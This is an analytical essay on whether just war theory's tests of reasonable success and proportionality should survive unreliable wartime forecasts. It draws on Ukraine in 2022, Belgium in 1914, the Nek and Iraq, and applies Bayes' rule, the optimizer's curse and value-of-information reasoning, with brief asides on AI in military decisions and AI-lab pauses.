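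The forecasts made in February 2022 did not all fail in the same way. The table compares the American ones with what happened. The forecasts of soldiers' deaths and of the fall of Kyiv come from General Milley's briefing.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Russia will invade | It did |
| Kyiv could fall within 72 hours | It held |
| 15,000 Ukrainian soldiers killed | Up to 13,000 killed in about a year, in figures Neilsen gives |
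| 4,000 Russian soldiers killed | 200,000 killed or wounded by February 2023, in a US estimate Neilsen gives |
| Russia will take over the country quickly | It did not; the war was still going on in Renic's account of January 2026 |

Wartime casualty figures are uncertain, and the Russian one includes the wounded. Even if only one in ten of the Russian casualties died, Russian deaths were five times the forecast. The Ukrainian figure looks fairly close to the forecast, probably by coincidence, because Milley expected a very short campaign. One war cannot show how well anyone forecasts deaths in general.

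The forecasts relied mostly on material evidence. Neilsen says such assessments consider military strength, economic resources, technology and operational experience, with little attention to morale or to help that arrives after the fighting starts. Russian leaders made much the same mistake. Neilsen thinks Putin was too optimistic partly because Russia had deceived itself, as well as others, about what its forces could do. Western analysts had no reason to flatter the Russian army, so national pride cannot fully explain the mistake.

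Agreement among so many experts must have made the forecast look stronger than it was. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Tetlock says that if several advisers each put the chance of something at 70 per cent but rely on quite different evidence, their combined estimate should be higher than 70 per cent, by an amount that depends on how diverse their views are. By the same reasoning, ten analysts who have all counted the same tanks add little to what one of them could say.

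Foreign aid makes the forecasts harder to grade, because governments decided how much to send partly based on what they expected to happen. Neilsen reports that the United States had provided about $75 billion by March 2023, $50 billion of it lethal aid. She argues that a country's prospects can improve after a war begins, and that Ukraine's did because Zelenskyy stayed and allies then sent help. A forecast that Ukraine would lose without that help might have been correct.

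Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ukraine had a 10 per cent chance of surviving without large-scale aid and a 50 per cent chance with it. If analysts put the chance of aid at 20 per cent, Ukraine's overall chance was 18 per cent. Once Ukraine had held Kyiv and the chance of aid had risen to 90 per cent, its overall chance was 46 per cent, even though analysts had not changed their assessment of either army. Officials who asked only whether Ukraine would survive would have received a forecast that depended partly on their own decisions about aid. Separate figures for survival with and without aid would have been more useful.

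In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, the military ethicist Renic (2026) writes that after three years Russia had still not met its military and political objectives. He thinks it is too early to say whether Ukraine's decisions were prudent. After Ukraine's successful counteroffensive in 2022, Milley was among those who urged it to seek a settlement on favourable terms. His first forecast was wrong, but that does not show that this advice was bad. The quality of the advice depends on what Russia would have offered and how the fighting since then compares with that offer.

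### Where the errors come from

Leaders have long overestimated their chances in war and underestimated the losses. Renic cites the philosopher Ned Dobos on the cognitive, psychological and moral reasons why they expect a quick, easy victory. Forecasting tournaments suggest that people can largely overcome this overconfidence if they are trained and their forecasts are scored. Politicians seldom get either, and a minister who admits that the chance of victory is 40 per cent may lose the argument to a colleague who claims it is 80.

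Other errors are harder to train away because forecasters' data don't include the information they need. Renic gives the example of Global Firepower, which ranks 145 militaries by measures such as size, equipment, finances and geography. None of these measures shows whether soldiers will hold a trench. In Vietnam, American officials relied on statistics, particularly the count of enemy dead, and underestimated how long the North Vietnamese and Vietcong would keep fighting. More accurate body counts would not have helped much, because officials could not tell from the number of dead how many more losses the enemy would accept.

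An enemy also responds to what its opponent does, whereas a storm is unaffected by the forecast. An army that learns where an attack is coming can move, and one that has studied the last war will try not to lose the same way again. War plans are therefore harder to test against the past than weather models are.

Aims change as well, as Zelenskyy's did. With the same result on the battlefield, a forecast that Ukraine would survive could be correct while a forecast that it would recover Crimea was wrong. Renic says that NATO's military victory in Libya in 2011 was never in doubt. A forecast that defined success as the defeat of Gaddafi's forces would have been accurate but too narrow, because the country disintegrated politically afterwards.

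### Would better tools help?

Renic expects governments to use AI in decisions about war but thinks it will do little to improve judgments of success. He accepts that such systems can process more intelligence than people can, and that they do not act out of revenge or panic. But he argues that success has no universal scale. What counts as winning varies so much between wars, and between stages of the same war, that comparing past cases may be irrelevant. A system that relies on patterns in those cases will also inherit any bias in the data, and it cannot measure will or luck well. Its mistakes may be as bad as a human analyst's but harder to find.

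Forecasters can predict whether Russian troops will control Kyiv on a particular date without a universal measure of success, which weakens the argument about scale. The tournament organizers scored hundreds of such questions by defining in advance what would count as a yes. A government could break success into questions like these, use the best forecasting tool for each, and then decide for itself which outcomes would make the war worth fighting. Carroll and Kenkel's result is also some evidence against Renic's view, because their machine-learning method got more information from records that researchers had been using badly.

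Neither piece of evidence settles how well today's AI systems can forecast war. In the tournament, people made the forecasts and an algorithm combined them, while Carroll and Kenkel used a statistical measure of past disputes. To show that an AI system improves on human judgment about a coming war, somebody would have to record its forecasts beforehand and compare them with those of good human forecasters and with a base rate. A test on past wars would be less convincing, because the system's training data may include how they ended.

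Renic also fears that, even if forecasts become more accurate, officials who receive a precise percentage will stop asking what a just peace would be and how much should be sacrificed for it. He points to reports that staff using Lavender, an AI system that Israel used to generate targets, often spent only about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike. Starting a war is a much bigger decision than choosing a target, and a cabinet would presumably take longer over it. But vague language is also dangerous, as Kennedy's experience shows, and a number at least lets somebody ask where it came from.

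### Which forecasts beat a base rate

Forecasters have the best record on questions that will have a clear answer within about a year. Part of the success test can be put as such a question, for example whether a capital will hold for a month, and so can part of the last-resort test, for example whether an invader will agree to talks before winter. A government that asks trained forecasters these questions has reason to prefer their answers to a base rate.

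Forecasts that look decades ahead have a mixed record. Specialists could tell which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. On border changes they did no better than other informed people, though both groups were more accurate than the base rate. The usual measure of strength predicts the outcome of a whole war almost no better than a guess. A machine-learned measure does better on disputes in general, but that does not show that a government's own forecast of victory would be more accurate than a forecast based on how often initiators have won since 1945, which is one time in three. Estimates of how many future invasions a defence will deter are worse still, because nobody can score them for accuracy.

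Famous failures are a poor guide to how accurate forecasts of war have been. People remember the forecasts about Kyiv, and the intelligence on Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war, because they were wrong. They less often remember the Belgian chief of staff who correctly said in 1914 that his army could not stop the Germans. Suppose two agencies each forecast the winners of 40 wars with 95 per cent confidence. A well-calibrated agency would get about two wrong. An overconfident one, whose predicted winners win only 70 per cent of the time, would get about 12 wrong. Both would probably have at least one embarrassing failure, so a critic who knows only about the failures could not tell which agency's forecasts to ignore.

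## The argument for setting unreliable forecasts aside

Because forecasts of war are so often wrong, some just war theorists want governments to stop relying on them when judging whether a war is permissible. Their reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Forecasts of a war's success and harm are unreliable.
2. A test that rests on unreliable judgments should not decide whether an act is permissible.
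3. Governments should therefore drop the prudential criteria or rank them below the deontological ones.

The theorists do not number the steps of this argument, and they combine it with others that are not about forecasting. Forecasts are "unreliable" here if their errors are often large and nobody can check beforehand how large the error is in a particular case.

The first premise is true of many forecasts but not all. Forecasters do fairly well on narrow questions about the coming year, and the Belgian chief of staff was right in 1914. In Political Theology Network, Joustra lists wars that peoples won against long odds. Poland vanished from the map in 1795 but regained its independence in 1918, and Simón Bolívar had to lead his armies to liberate Venezuela at least three times. A strict success test would have ruled these struggles out. But because everyone on this list eventually won,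 it can't show how often apparently hopeless wars succeed. Joustra also mentions Constantinople in 1453 and Baghdad in 1258, whose defenders lost.

Even if both premises are true, they are a better reason to demote the prudential criteria than to drop them. Similarly, a jury should not convict someone on the word of one unreliable witness, but it may still consider the testimony.

Dropping the success test also corrects only for forecasts that are too pessimistic, as they were about Ukraine. The test can forbid a war but cannot make an unjust one permissible, so dropping it would permit some wars and make none harder to justify. Leaders who start wars are more often too optimistic, and an optimistic leader will judge that the war passes the test anyway. If optimism is the more common error, premise 1 is a reason for a stricter test.

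Someone who thinks that killing always needs a justification could use the two premises to reach the opposite conclusion. If no government can show that its war will do more good than harm, perhaps no government may fight. James Turner Johnson sees a similar tendency in modern Catholic teaching, which starts from a presumption against war and, he thinks, gives the prudential criteria too much attention. Braun reports that Johnson calls the result "a form of crypto-pacifism". To reach conclusion 3, the argument must therefore also assume that a war with a just cause and unknown prospects is permissible until somebody shows otherwise. This assumption is plausible for a country under invasion, but much less so for a country planning to invade.

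### Morkevičius and Neilsen on abandoning the test

Morkevičius calls estimating a war's chances "fiendishly difficult" and says that few theorists know enough military and political science to do it accurately. She also thinks that applying a scientific-sounding concept to what is essentially "a judgment of art" may distort moral reasoning. This goes further than premise 2, because an unreliable test that gives people false security is worse than having no test.

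A cabinet told of a "70 per cent probability of success" may stop asking what the figure assumes. But the test does not require a percentage, and vague wording can also mislead, as it misled Kennedy. A government could admit that its prospects are a matter of judgment and still ask whether they are good enough. The theorists' lack of expertise is a good reason for philosophers to be modest about judging particular wars, but a weaker reason for a defence ministry to stop making estimates.

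Public Discourse (2023) agrees that these assessments are extremely hard and often reach opposite conclusions. It leaves them to the prudential judgment of the political leader or commander in charge. That keeps the test but has it applied by the people who are probably most inclined to overestimate their chances.

Before she considers rejecting the test, Neilsen considers widening its definition of success to include weakening the invader, strengthening alliances, or reaching a stalemate or an armistice like the one that has held in Korea for 70 years. She concedes that "success" might then mean anything, and that governments could apply the word with hindsight. The wider definition does not make forecasting easier either. She counts Finland's and Sweden's applications to join NATO among the benefits of Ukraine's resistance, but Zelenskyy could hardly have relied on them in the first days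 of the invasion.

She argues for rejecting the criterion because she thinks war is too uncertain for anyone to know whether a state's prospects are sufficient. She also asks why traditionalists, who treat success as a consideration but not a requirement, keep the criterion at all if a strong enough just cause can so easily override poor prospects.

Ukraine's defence turned out not to be hopeless, which is good evidence that forecasts can be badly wrong but weak evidence that a country has a right to fight a hopeless war. Buzar thinks Ukraine would have had that right even if the predictions of its fall had been correct, because its survival as a state was at stake.

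### Objections that accurate forecasts would not answer

Suppose a small country is invaded, and a perfectly calibrated adviser puts its chance of victory at 3 per cent. Premise 1 is then false, but a strict success test still forbids the country to defend itself. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has a reason to reject the test that better forecasting would not remove.

Part of the objection is that the test favours the strong. Morkevičius says its current form reinforces existing disparities of power. Neilsen worries that it discourages rebels against unjust regimes and gives states a reason to acquire more powerful weapons, perhaps nuclear ones. Lang (2024), in *Against the Odds*, puts the complaint as a rule about bullies: "the bigger the bully, the less morally acceptable it is to resist him."

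Lang then answers that a man who stands up to a stronger attacker risks mainly himself, whereas a government orders soldiers to fight, and their lives are worth as much as anyone else's. Civilians will die too, especially if the invader ignores the rules of war. The test protects these soldiers and civilians, even if it also helps the aggressor. It also does not justify the aggression, since an aggressor that is sure to win still lacks a just cause. But this answer does not completely remove the unfairness. If two countries have equally good reasons to resist, the weaker one has less permission to do so, and more accurate forecasts would only help governments apply that rule more consistently.

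The other part of the objection is that a people may have a right to resist even when resistance is hopeless. Neilsen asks why Ukrainians who want to fight should not decide this for themselves. McInerney also considers popular support important in the case of Belgium. He quotes a wartime writer, Gerlache, who claimed that even after all the country had suffered, any Belgian would say "if it had to be done again we should do the same". This was one patriot's impression rather than a survey result, though nothing suggests that most Belgians disagreed.

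Consent makes a stronger case if people know what they are consenting to. Lang thinks popular support may help to justify resistance as long as citizens have adequate information about the odds. Meeting that condition requires a forecast, and a government that considers its estimate worthless has nothing to tell them about the odds. Neilsen cites a Gallup poll in which 91 per cent of Ukrainians defined winning as recovering all their territory. The poll did not measure how many would have accepted a 3 per cent chance of recovering it.

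Some other defences of hopeless resistance also need a forecast, though of something other than victory. Kuo (2014) argues that a state may fight a war it will probably lose if the enemy intends to massacre its people once they surrender, since surrender would then be at least as harmful as fighting. He thinks the state may fight if the enemy would choose its victims at random, but should not if they would all belong to one group, although members of that group may defend themselves. He makes an exception when the group is most of the population, and suggests 80 per cent as a clear case. A government that follows this advice has to predict an occupier's conduct in some detail.

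The philosopher Daniel Statman avoids the need for prediction by saying that victims who fight back defend their honour, even if they cannot save their lives or property. Kuo objects that this nearly eliminates the success requirement, because anyone who fights back would then succeed.

Pruss (2022), in *The probability of success condition for a just war*, gives a different reason for dropping the success test, which holds only if the forecast is good. In his invented case, Kneebonia has declared war on Elbonia and fired its only missile at a centuries-old cathedral. Elbonia can parachute its one soldier onto the missile control building to divert the missile into the sea. She has a 1 per cent chance of success, and the worst that will probably happen to her is capture. Pruss thinks this war is justified because so little is at risk. He would therefore drop the success test and keep the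 proportionality test, which would take the probabilities into account. He still considers the success test a useful rule of thumb in ordinary wars, where failure kills many people.

Conclusion 3 goes much further than dropping a single criterion, as Pruss's proposal shows. If poor forecasts are a reason to abandon the success test, they are also a reason to abandon proportionality and last resort. Neilsen and Morkevičius argue only against the success test.

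### Ranking the criteria instead

Johnson would keep all the prudential criteria but treat them as secondary. In a passage Braun quotes, Johnson accepts that a war may meet the deontological criteria and still be unlikely to succeed, or likely to do more harm than good. He thinks a government should take this into account in a particular decision. But he calls it a misuse of the criteria to claim that poor prospects remove "all moral justification" for using force.

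This gives Braun an answer to Neilsen's question about why traditionalists keep the success test. A government could decide not to fight because its prospects are poor, even though fighting would have been justified. The answer works only if poor prospects sometimes change the decision. But Braun also says that the deontological criteria "trump" the prudential ones, and if they always did, ranking the success test second would be the same as dropping it.

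According to First Things' *The Justice in Just War*, the prudential criteria come second on the classical view because each of the other three criteria serves a political good: authority serves order, right intention serves peace, and just cause serves justice. The prudential criteria are important but, in Johnson's words, "of a qualitatively different character". Johnson also complains that the US Catholic bishops give equal weight to contingent and absolute criteria, according to Saint Mary's College of California's *The Paradox of a Just War*. A contingent judgment depends on circumstances, but it may still be reliable, as the Belgian chief of staff's was. Johnson's ranking therefore does not seem to need premise 1.

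Braun's version does not need it either, although he begins from the difficulty of applying the test. He takes the distinction between wars of necessity and wars of choice from the American foreign policy expert Richard Haass. A war of necessity protects vital interests that a state cannot protect by any other means. If the interests are lesser or other policies are available, the war is one of choice. Haass considers the 1991 war against Iraq a war of necessity and the 2003 invasion a war of choice. Braun argues that a government's primary duty is to the common good of its own people, and that abandoning a just defence merely because the attacker is stronger would betray that duty. It might also reward aggression, as the philosopher Brian Orend warns.

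Braun gives success more weight in Iraq than in Ukraine because the invaders' own common good was not under direct threat. Unreliable forecasts can't explain his ranking, since forecasts of what would follow the fall of Saddam Hussein were surely no more reliable than forecasts of the battle for Kyiv. The stakes explain it, and would do so equally well if every forecast were perfect, because a country with more to lose can reasonably accept worse odds.

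But a government also has to predict how much is at stake. To call a war necessary in Haass's sense, it must judge that diplomacy and sanctions would fail, which is most of the last-resort test. Buzar's exception for survival also depends on knowing what surrender would bring. He discusses the island of Melos, which Athens ordered to join its alliance in 416 BC. The Melians refused, hoping for help from Sparta and the gods, and the Athenians destroyed them. Buzar thinks they should have weighed their chances, because by submitting they would have lost their independence in foreign affairs but not their lives. But the Melians had to guess how Athens would rule them after a surrender, and Buzar admits that this remains unclear.

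A war can also move from one category to the other. By 2024, Buzar considered Ukraine's survival at least provisionally secure, so he thought its aim of recovering all its pre-2014 territory now had to pass the success test. Ukraine's cause was as just as before, but the country had less to lose by negotiating.

The Iraq war also suggests that ranking prudence too low is dangerous. Braun notes that Johnson and the theologian Nigel Biggar approved of the 2003 invasion, emphasizing the deontological criteria, while critics feared that removing even a brutal dictator might have unforeseeable effects. The chaos that followed eventually led to the rise of the so-called Islamic State. Braun acknowledges that holding this against Johnson and Biggar involves some hindsight, and one war cannot settle the matter. Still, the critics gave a useful warning without being able to predict what would go wrong.

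### Keeping the test

The political scientist Frances Harbour accepted in 2011 that estimates of success can be wrong and concluded that governments should need better evidence. Buzar reports that she prefers "reasonable probability" to "hope" or "chance", because almost every war offers some hope. A storm helped save England from the Spanish Armada in 1588, but the British could not sensibly have counted on another if Germany had invaded in 1940. Harbour also wants leaders to accept moral responsibility for the consequences of a possible failure.

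Her approach deals better with overconfidence than abolition does, because a leader who expects an easy victory has to say why. Responsibility for failure also gives a leader a reason to look for a better forecast, though it does not improve one by itself. The burden is heaviest for a country under sudden attack. In February 2022 much of the evidence in Ukraine's favour, such as how its soldiers would fight and how much its allies would send, did not yet exist. Harbour reduces this difficulty by counting aims short of military victory. On Political Theology Network's reading of her, a state that cannot win outright may need only to outlast its opponent.

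The US Catholic bishops also keep the test while admitting it is hard to apply. In a pastoral letter quoted by Political Theology Network, they say the test is meant to prevent an irrational resort to force or hopeless resistance when the result will be disproportionate or futile. But they allow that defending key values against great odds may sometimes be a "proportionate" witness. That exception would probably cover Belgium. It also makes it easy for a government to decide that its own values are the key ones.

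Helen Frowe's defence depends on who is harmed. *Honorable Survivors* describes her example of a woman who cannot stop a rapist by fighting back but breaks his wrist. Her resistance seems permissible even though it is futile, and it hurts only the attacker. Frowe thinks futile self-defence is wrong when it exposes bystanders to significant harm. She applies the same moral standards to war, so she thinks it is wrong for states as well as individuals. War almost always endangers people other than the aggressor.

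Neilsen replies that the civilians of an invaded country are not bystanders, because the army fights on their behalf, they may gain even from a partial success, and many of them volunteer. This is a good reply for the volunteers, but it is less convincing for conscripts, young children and adults who would rather surrender, and it does not cover people abroad. Political Theology Network reports that *The Economist* estimated in 2022 that Ukraine's food exports provided enough calories for 400 million people, mostly in Africa and Asia. Russia was to blame for the war that disrupted those exports, but a government that takes Frowe's objection seriously should still ask how its decision to fight will affect people who had no say in it.

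The success requirement can also rest on a difference between states and individuals. Uniacke (2014), in *Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success*, argues that it comes from the nature of political authority and responsibility, which personal self-defence does not involve. On this view, someone may take a hopeless risk with her own life, but a government has to answer for the lives of others. Uniacke and Frowe disagree about whether the morality of war is continuous with that of self-defence, but both give reasons why a government should care about its chances. Neither needs to claim that forecasts of war are accurate, because those reasons still apply when the chances are hard to estimate.

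### Why unreliable does not mean uninformative

Premise 2 treats an unreliable judgment as if it contained no information. Suppose a military academy takes 200 past wars and, using only what people knew at the start, labels the defender's position "hopeless" in 100 of them and "promising" in the other 100. It then finds that defenders won 20 of the "hopeless" wars and 60 of the "promising" ones. The academy was wrong in 60 of the 200 cases, which is a poor record. Yet defenders whose positions it labeled "promising" were three times as likely to win, so a government would want to know which label its own position got.

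The labels would be worthless only if defenders won equally often in both groups. The capability ratio of the two sides is close to worthless as a predictor, and a government with no other evidence would be right to give it very little weight. So premise 2 is reasonable for some forecasts. A more defensible version is that an unreliable forecast is not enough by itself to rule out an act, which leaves open how much weight the forecast should have.

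Dropping a test also implies a judgment about the consequences it covers. A government that ignores proportionality will act the same way whether it expects 5,000 deaths or 500,000, so in practice it treats both as acceptable. Someone who drops the test because the estimates are poor may not have intended that judgment. A strict success test implies a similar judgment, because a government that will not fight until it can confidently forecast victory treats occupation as acceptable in the meantime.

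Ignorance of the consequences can even make the chance of success more important. Tomasz M., a reader of Pruss's essay, changes the story of the Elbonian soldier so that nobody knows how the enemy will react if it captures her. The mission still looks proportionate, because the harms Elbonia can foresee are small. But with a 99 per cent chance of failure, Elbonia is almost certain to face that reaction. A reasonable chance of success would make it less likely to suffer harms it cannot estimate.

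### The Nek, 1915

Neilsen accepts that some fighting is senseless. Her example is the battle of the Nek, at Gallipoli, where Australian troops charged Ottoman trenches in waves and were shot down. She calls sending soldiers to inevitable death "plainly morally abhorrent" and suggests moving the success test from the conditions for starting a war to the rules for conducting one.

Anyone who condemns the order for another charge has to predict that the charge will fail. If the fog of war made all such predictions worthless, nobody could object to the order on that ground. Neilsen could reply that a battle is easier to forecast than a war. That was true at the Nek, because the officers could see what had happened to the men who went first. But then whether a forecast should count depends on how good the evidence is, and a government sometimes has very good evidence about a whole war.

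A country might have a tiny army, no allies and no prospect of harming or deterring its invader. Every battle it fought would be as futile as the attack at the Nek. If the success test applied only to the conduct of war, the government would be allowed to go to war even though its officers would not be allowed to order any attack. It would make more sense to apply the test before the war begins.

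Belgium's leaders had as much reason to expect defeat as the officers at the Nek, yet most commentators defend Belgium's decision to resist and hardly anyone defends the later charges at the Nek. The reliability of the forecasts cannot explain the difference. Belgium was defending its independence, its people seem to have supported the decision, and its resistance might have deterred other invasions, while the men at the Nek had nothing comparable to gain from another charge.

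## How much weight an unreliable forecast should carry

If an unreliable forecast can still contain information, a government needs a way to decide how much weight to give it. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has a standard method for forecasters with a recorded history of errors. It also has several competing rules for forecasters whose errors nobody can check, but these can lead to opposite decisions.

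### Learning from a prediction of defeat

The standard method is Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Write W for a war the defender wins, L for one it loses, and D for a prediction of defeat. The probability of winning, given that analysts have predicted defeat, is

P(W | D) = P(D | W) × P(W) / [P(D | W) × P(W) + P(D | L) × P(L)].

In words, count all the wars in which analysts predict defeat and find the share that defenders win anyway.

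In an invented case, defenders win 40 per cent of wars of a certain kind. Analysts predict defeat in 80 per cent of the wars that defenders lose and in 50 per cent of those they win. Out of 100 wars, they predict defeat correctly in 48 and mistakenly in 20. After a prediction of defeat, the chance of winning is therefore 20/68, or about 29 per cent.

These analysts are wrong about a third of the time, since they also predict victory in 12 wars that defenders lose. But their prediction of defeat still lowers the estimated chance of winning by 11 percentage points, from 40 per cent to 29, and a prediction of victory would raise it to 62.5 per cent. If they instead predicted defeat in 80 per cent of the wars defenders win and 80 per cent of the wars they lose, the estimate would stay at 40 per cent, so the forecast should carry no weight.

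The weight of a forecast of defeat depends on how much more often analysts predict defeat before a loss than before a win. Here the ratio is 80 to 50, or 1.6. Multiplying the initial odds of losing, 1.5 to 1, by 1.6 gives 2.4 to 1, which is the same 29 per cent chance of winning.

How often the analysts are wrong does not show how useful their predictions are. An analyst who always predicts defeat will be right in 60 of the 100 wars but give the government no information. One who predicts defeat in 90 per cent of the wars that defenders win and 60 per cent of those they lose will be right in only 40, but a government that knew this record could use the predictions. If this analyst predicted defeat, the government should raise its estimate of the chance of winning from 40 to 50 per cent.

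To show that forecasts of war deserve no weight, someone would have to show that analysts predict a quick collapse about as often for countries that hold out as for countries that fall. The mistaken forecasts about Kyiv are one case, and nobody seems to have collected the others.

The starting probability can matter more than the forecast. Since 1945, states that started wars have failed to win about two times in three. If a defender took two-thirds as its chance of avoiding defeat, the same prediction would lower that chance to 56 per cent. The prediction changes the estimate by only 11 points, while the choice of which past wars to compare with the present one changes it by 27.

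### When the forecast changes the decision

A forecast changes a go or no-go decision only if it moves the probability of success across the break-even point. For a war, that point is the chance of winning at which the expected good equals the expected harm. It was 30 per cent in the earlier example, where winning was worth 100 units and fighting did 30 units of harm. A government that put its chance of winning at 40 per cent would fight, but a prediction of defeat would lower its estimate to just under 30 per cent, and it would decide not to.

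In this example, the government would fight whatever the analysts predicted if the losses from fighting were only 20 units, and would hold back even after a prediction of victory if they were 70. Before asking for a forecast, a defence ministry can check whether any prediction would change its decision. In some wars it will find that none would, so arguing over the analysts' reliability is a waste of time.

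In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) complain that officials often receive forecasts that aren't relevant to any decision. Knowing that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening does not help much if nobody has estimated how a particular policy would change that chance. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as what would happen under different levels of investment.

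### Biased and interested forecasters

Bayes' rule already allows for a known bias. The analysts in the example are too pessimistic, because they predict defeat in 68 wars out of 100 and defenders lose only 60, but the figure of 29 per cent includes a correction for this. A government can also correct numerical forecasts. If defenders have won a quarter of the wars in which a service gave them a 10 per cent chance, the government can treat the service's next forecast of 10 per cent as 25 per cent. This correction works only while the bias stays the same, and analysts who have just been embarrassed by underrating a defender may overrate the next one.

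An unknown bias is harder to correct, but it is not always a reason to ignore the forecast. If the government thinks it equally likely that its analysts are as good as described above or that they predict defeat in 80 per cent of wars whether or not the war can be won, a prediction of defeat leaves the chance of winning at 35 per cent. Doubt about the analysts has cut the forecast's effect by more than half. It has also changed the decision, because 35 per cent is above the break-even point. Asking the same analysts again would not help much, because they would probably repeat their error.

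Some forecasters want a particular decision. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, lists "conflating science and advocacy" among the common faults of policy analysis, meaning choosing assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion. A general who wants a war might predict victory in 95 per cent of the wars his side would win and 90 per cent of those it would lose. If the chance of winning is initially 40 per cent, his prediction of victory raises it only to 41 per cent. His prediction of defeat lowers it to 25 per cent, because he predicts defeat rarely, but twice as often in wars his side would lose. A government can therefore learn a good deal from an adviser who wants a particular decision, but mostly when he argues against it.

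By the same reasoning, a company's assurance that its new model will do little harm deserves less weight than its warning that the model will do a lot. The difference shrinks if the company also gains from making its product sound powerful. Sarma and colleagues recommend that institutions forecasting AI progress be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Independence removes one motive for bias, but independent forecasters who all rely on the same company's figures may still share its errors.

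### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Forecasts can mislead a government even if each one is honest and unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that if someone always picks the option with the highest estimated value, the results will on average be worse than estimated. An option can rank first because it is good or because somebody overestimated it, so picking the highest estimate favors overestimated options as well as good ones.

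Their simplest example has three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of one unit. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment from choosing that option is 0.85. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, reproduces their figures of 0.56 for two options and 1.54 for ten.

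Suppose a general staff draws up three war plans, none of them better than not fighting. Its estimates of their value have errors with a standard deviation of 20, in the units of the war example. On average, the best-looking plan will seem 17 units better than staying at peace. If the staff draws up ten such plans, the best-looking one will seem about 31 units better, even though the extra planning hasn't improved the war's actual prospects.

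The problem shrinks when the options' true values differ. If they are one standard deviation apart, the best-looking of three options is actually the best 73 per cent of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the original paper's figure of 0.22, which came from an error in their simulation. Disappointment also shrinks when the estimates share mistakes. If forecasters overrate the army's morale by the same amount in all three plans, that mistake won't affect which plan comes top, though it will still affect the choice between fighting and not fighting.

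*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post, stresses that the choice need not be bad, since the option that looks best may still be the best available. This is less reassuring when a government is deciding whether to act at all, because an inflated estimate can make a bad plan look better than holding back. This can happen even with a single plan. If the plan is worth nothing and the staff approves it only when its estimate is positive, the approved estimates will average about 16 units. For the same reason, an AI developer that tests ten sets of safeguards and picks the one with the lowest estimated risk will tend to underestimate the remaining risk.

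Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior estimate, meaning what one would have expected before the analysis. If the true values of war plans vary around zero about as much as the errors in the estimates do, the government should halve each estimate, so a plan that seems to be worth 17 units counts as 8.5. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the prior. This is hard for wars, which are few and varied, but a government that leaves the estimate unadjusted also makes an assumption, that its planners' errors are negligible.

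### What waiting is worth

A government that distrusts its forecast can wait for a better one. The value of waiting depends on how likely the better forecast is to change the decision and how much better the new decision would be.

In the running example, a government that acts without hearing its analysts will fight, with an expected net value of 10 units. If it hears them first, it will fight only when they predict victory, which happens in 32 per cent of cases, and its expected value rises to 10.4. The forecast could reverse a decision to go to war, but it is worth only 0.4 of a unit because fighting after a prediction of defeat is only slightly worse than holding back. A perfect forecast would be worth 18 units. A forecast that predicted defeat in 90 per cent of the wars that would be lost and 20 per cent of those that would be won would be worth 10.6.

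The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Skyrms sets out the proof in *The Value of Knowledge*. Someone who sees the evidence first can choose the best act for each possible result, which on average does at least as well as choosing one act for all of them. It does better if the evidence might change the choice. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds an earlier version of the argument in a paper Hosiasson published in 1931, and Frank Ramsey had sketched another in an unpublished note.

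Skyrms also lists the theorem's assumptions. One is that looking for the information does not affect the outcome. He illustrates this with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When Abbott asks if he is sure it is dry, Costello replies that he lit it a little while ago to check. Similarly, a government that sends troops across a border to test an enemy's defences may start the war it was trying to assess. Another assumption is that the decision-maker will use the evidence correctly and knows that they will. Morkevičius's worry about false security applies here, because ministers who treat a 70 per cent chance as a certainty might do better without the number.

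Getting better information also usually has a downside. If waiting for the better analysts leaves the defender 12 units worse off whatever it then decides, perhaps because the enemy uses the time to dig in, that loss exceeds the value of the forecast, and the government should act on the evidence it has.

When waiting does little harm and acting is hard to undo, there is more reason to wait. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, draws on economic research showing that a positive expected value is generally not enough to justify an irreversible investment, because a firm that commits now gives up the chance to decide later with better information. By the same reasoning, an expected gain of 10 units may not be enough to justify starting a war of choice this month. The argument applies only when the decision can really be postponed, and Ukraine could not postpone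 its decision whether to fight once Russian troops were advancing on Kyiv.

The same model includes a third option, a pilot, in which the firm pays a limited cost to learn before it commits. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) likewise distinguishes learning by doing, which can irreversibly expand a dangerous technology, from learning by waiting, which delays its benefits. An AI developer can learn things from a small release that it could not learn by keeping the model in-house. Governments have fewer ways to try out a war, because an enemy may answer a limited strike with a full campaign.

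A decision to wait also relies on a forecast. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI laboratory that slows down so that safety research can catch up. A pause stops the danger from training stronger models, but the danger from models already in use continues every month. In his scenario, safety research needs at least 17.2 months to reduce the monthly risk of catastrophe to a set ceiling, and the laboratory can spend at most 30 months on development before a rival might overtake it.

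That plan can work only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. He took the scenario's figures from the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and acknowledges that nobody has measured how much protection a month of research provides. Someone who wants to pause because forecasts of AI risk are unreliable therefore still needs to estimate what the pause will achieve. Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which observable events should prompt a reassessment, such as an AI system completing a several-week software project on its own.

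### When no single probability is defensible

The analysis so far requires a starting probability and a record of past forecasts, and often a government has neither. Its officials may be able to defend a range for the chance of winning, such as 10 to 60 per cent, but no particular number within it. Manski describes several rules for such cases. The table applies them to the same war, in which winning is worth 100 units and fighting costs 30.

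| | Net value if the chance is 10% | Net value if the chance is 60% | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | −20 | +30 | −20 | 20 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

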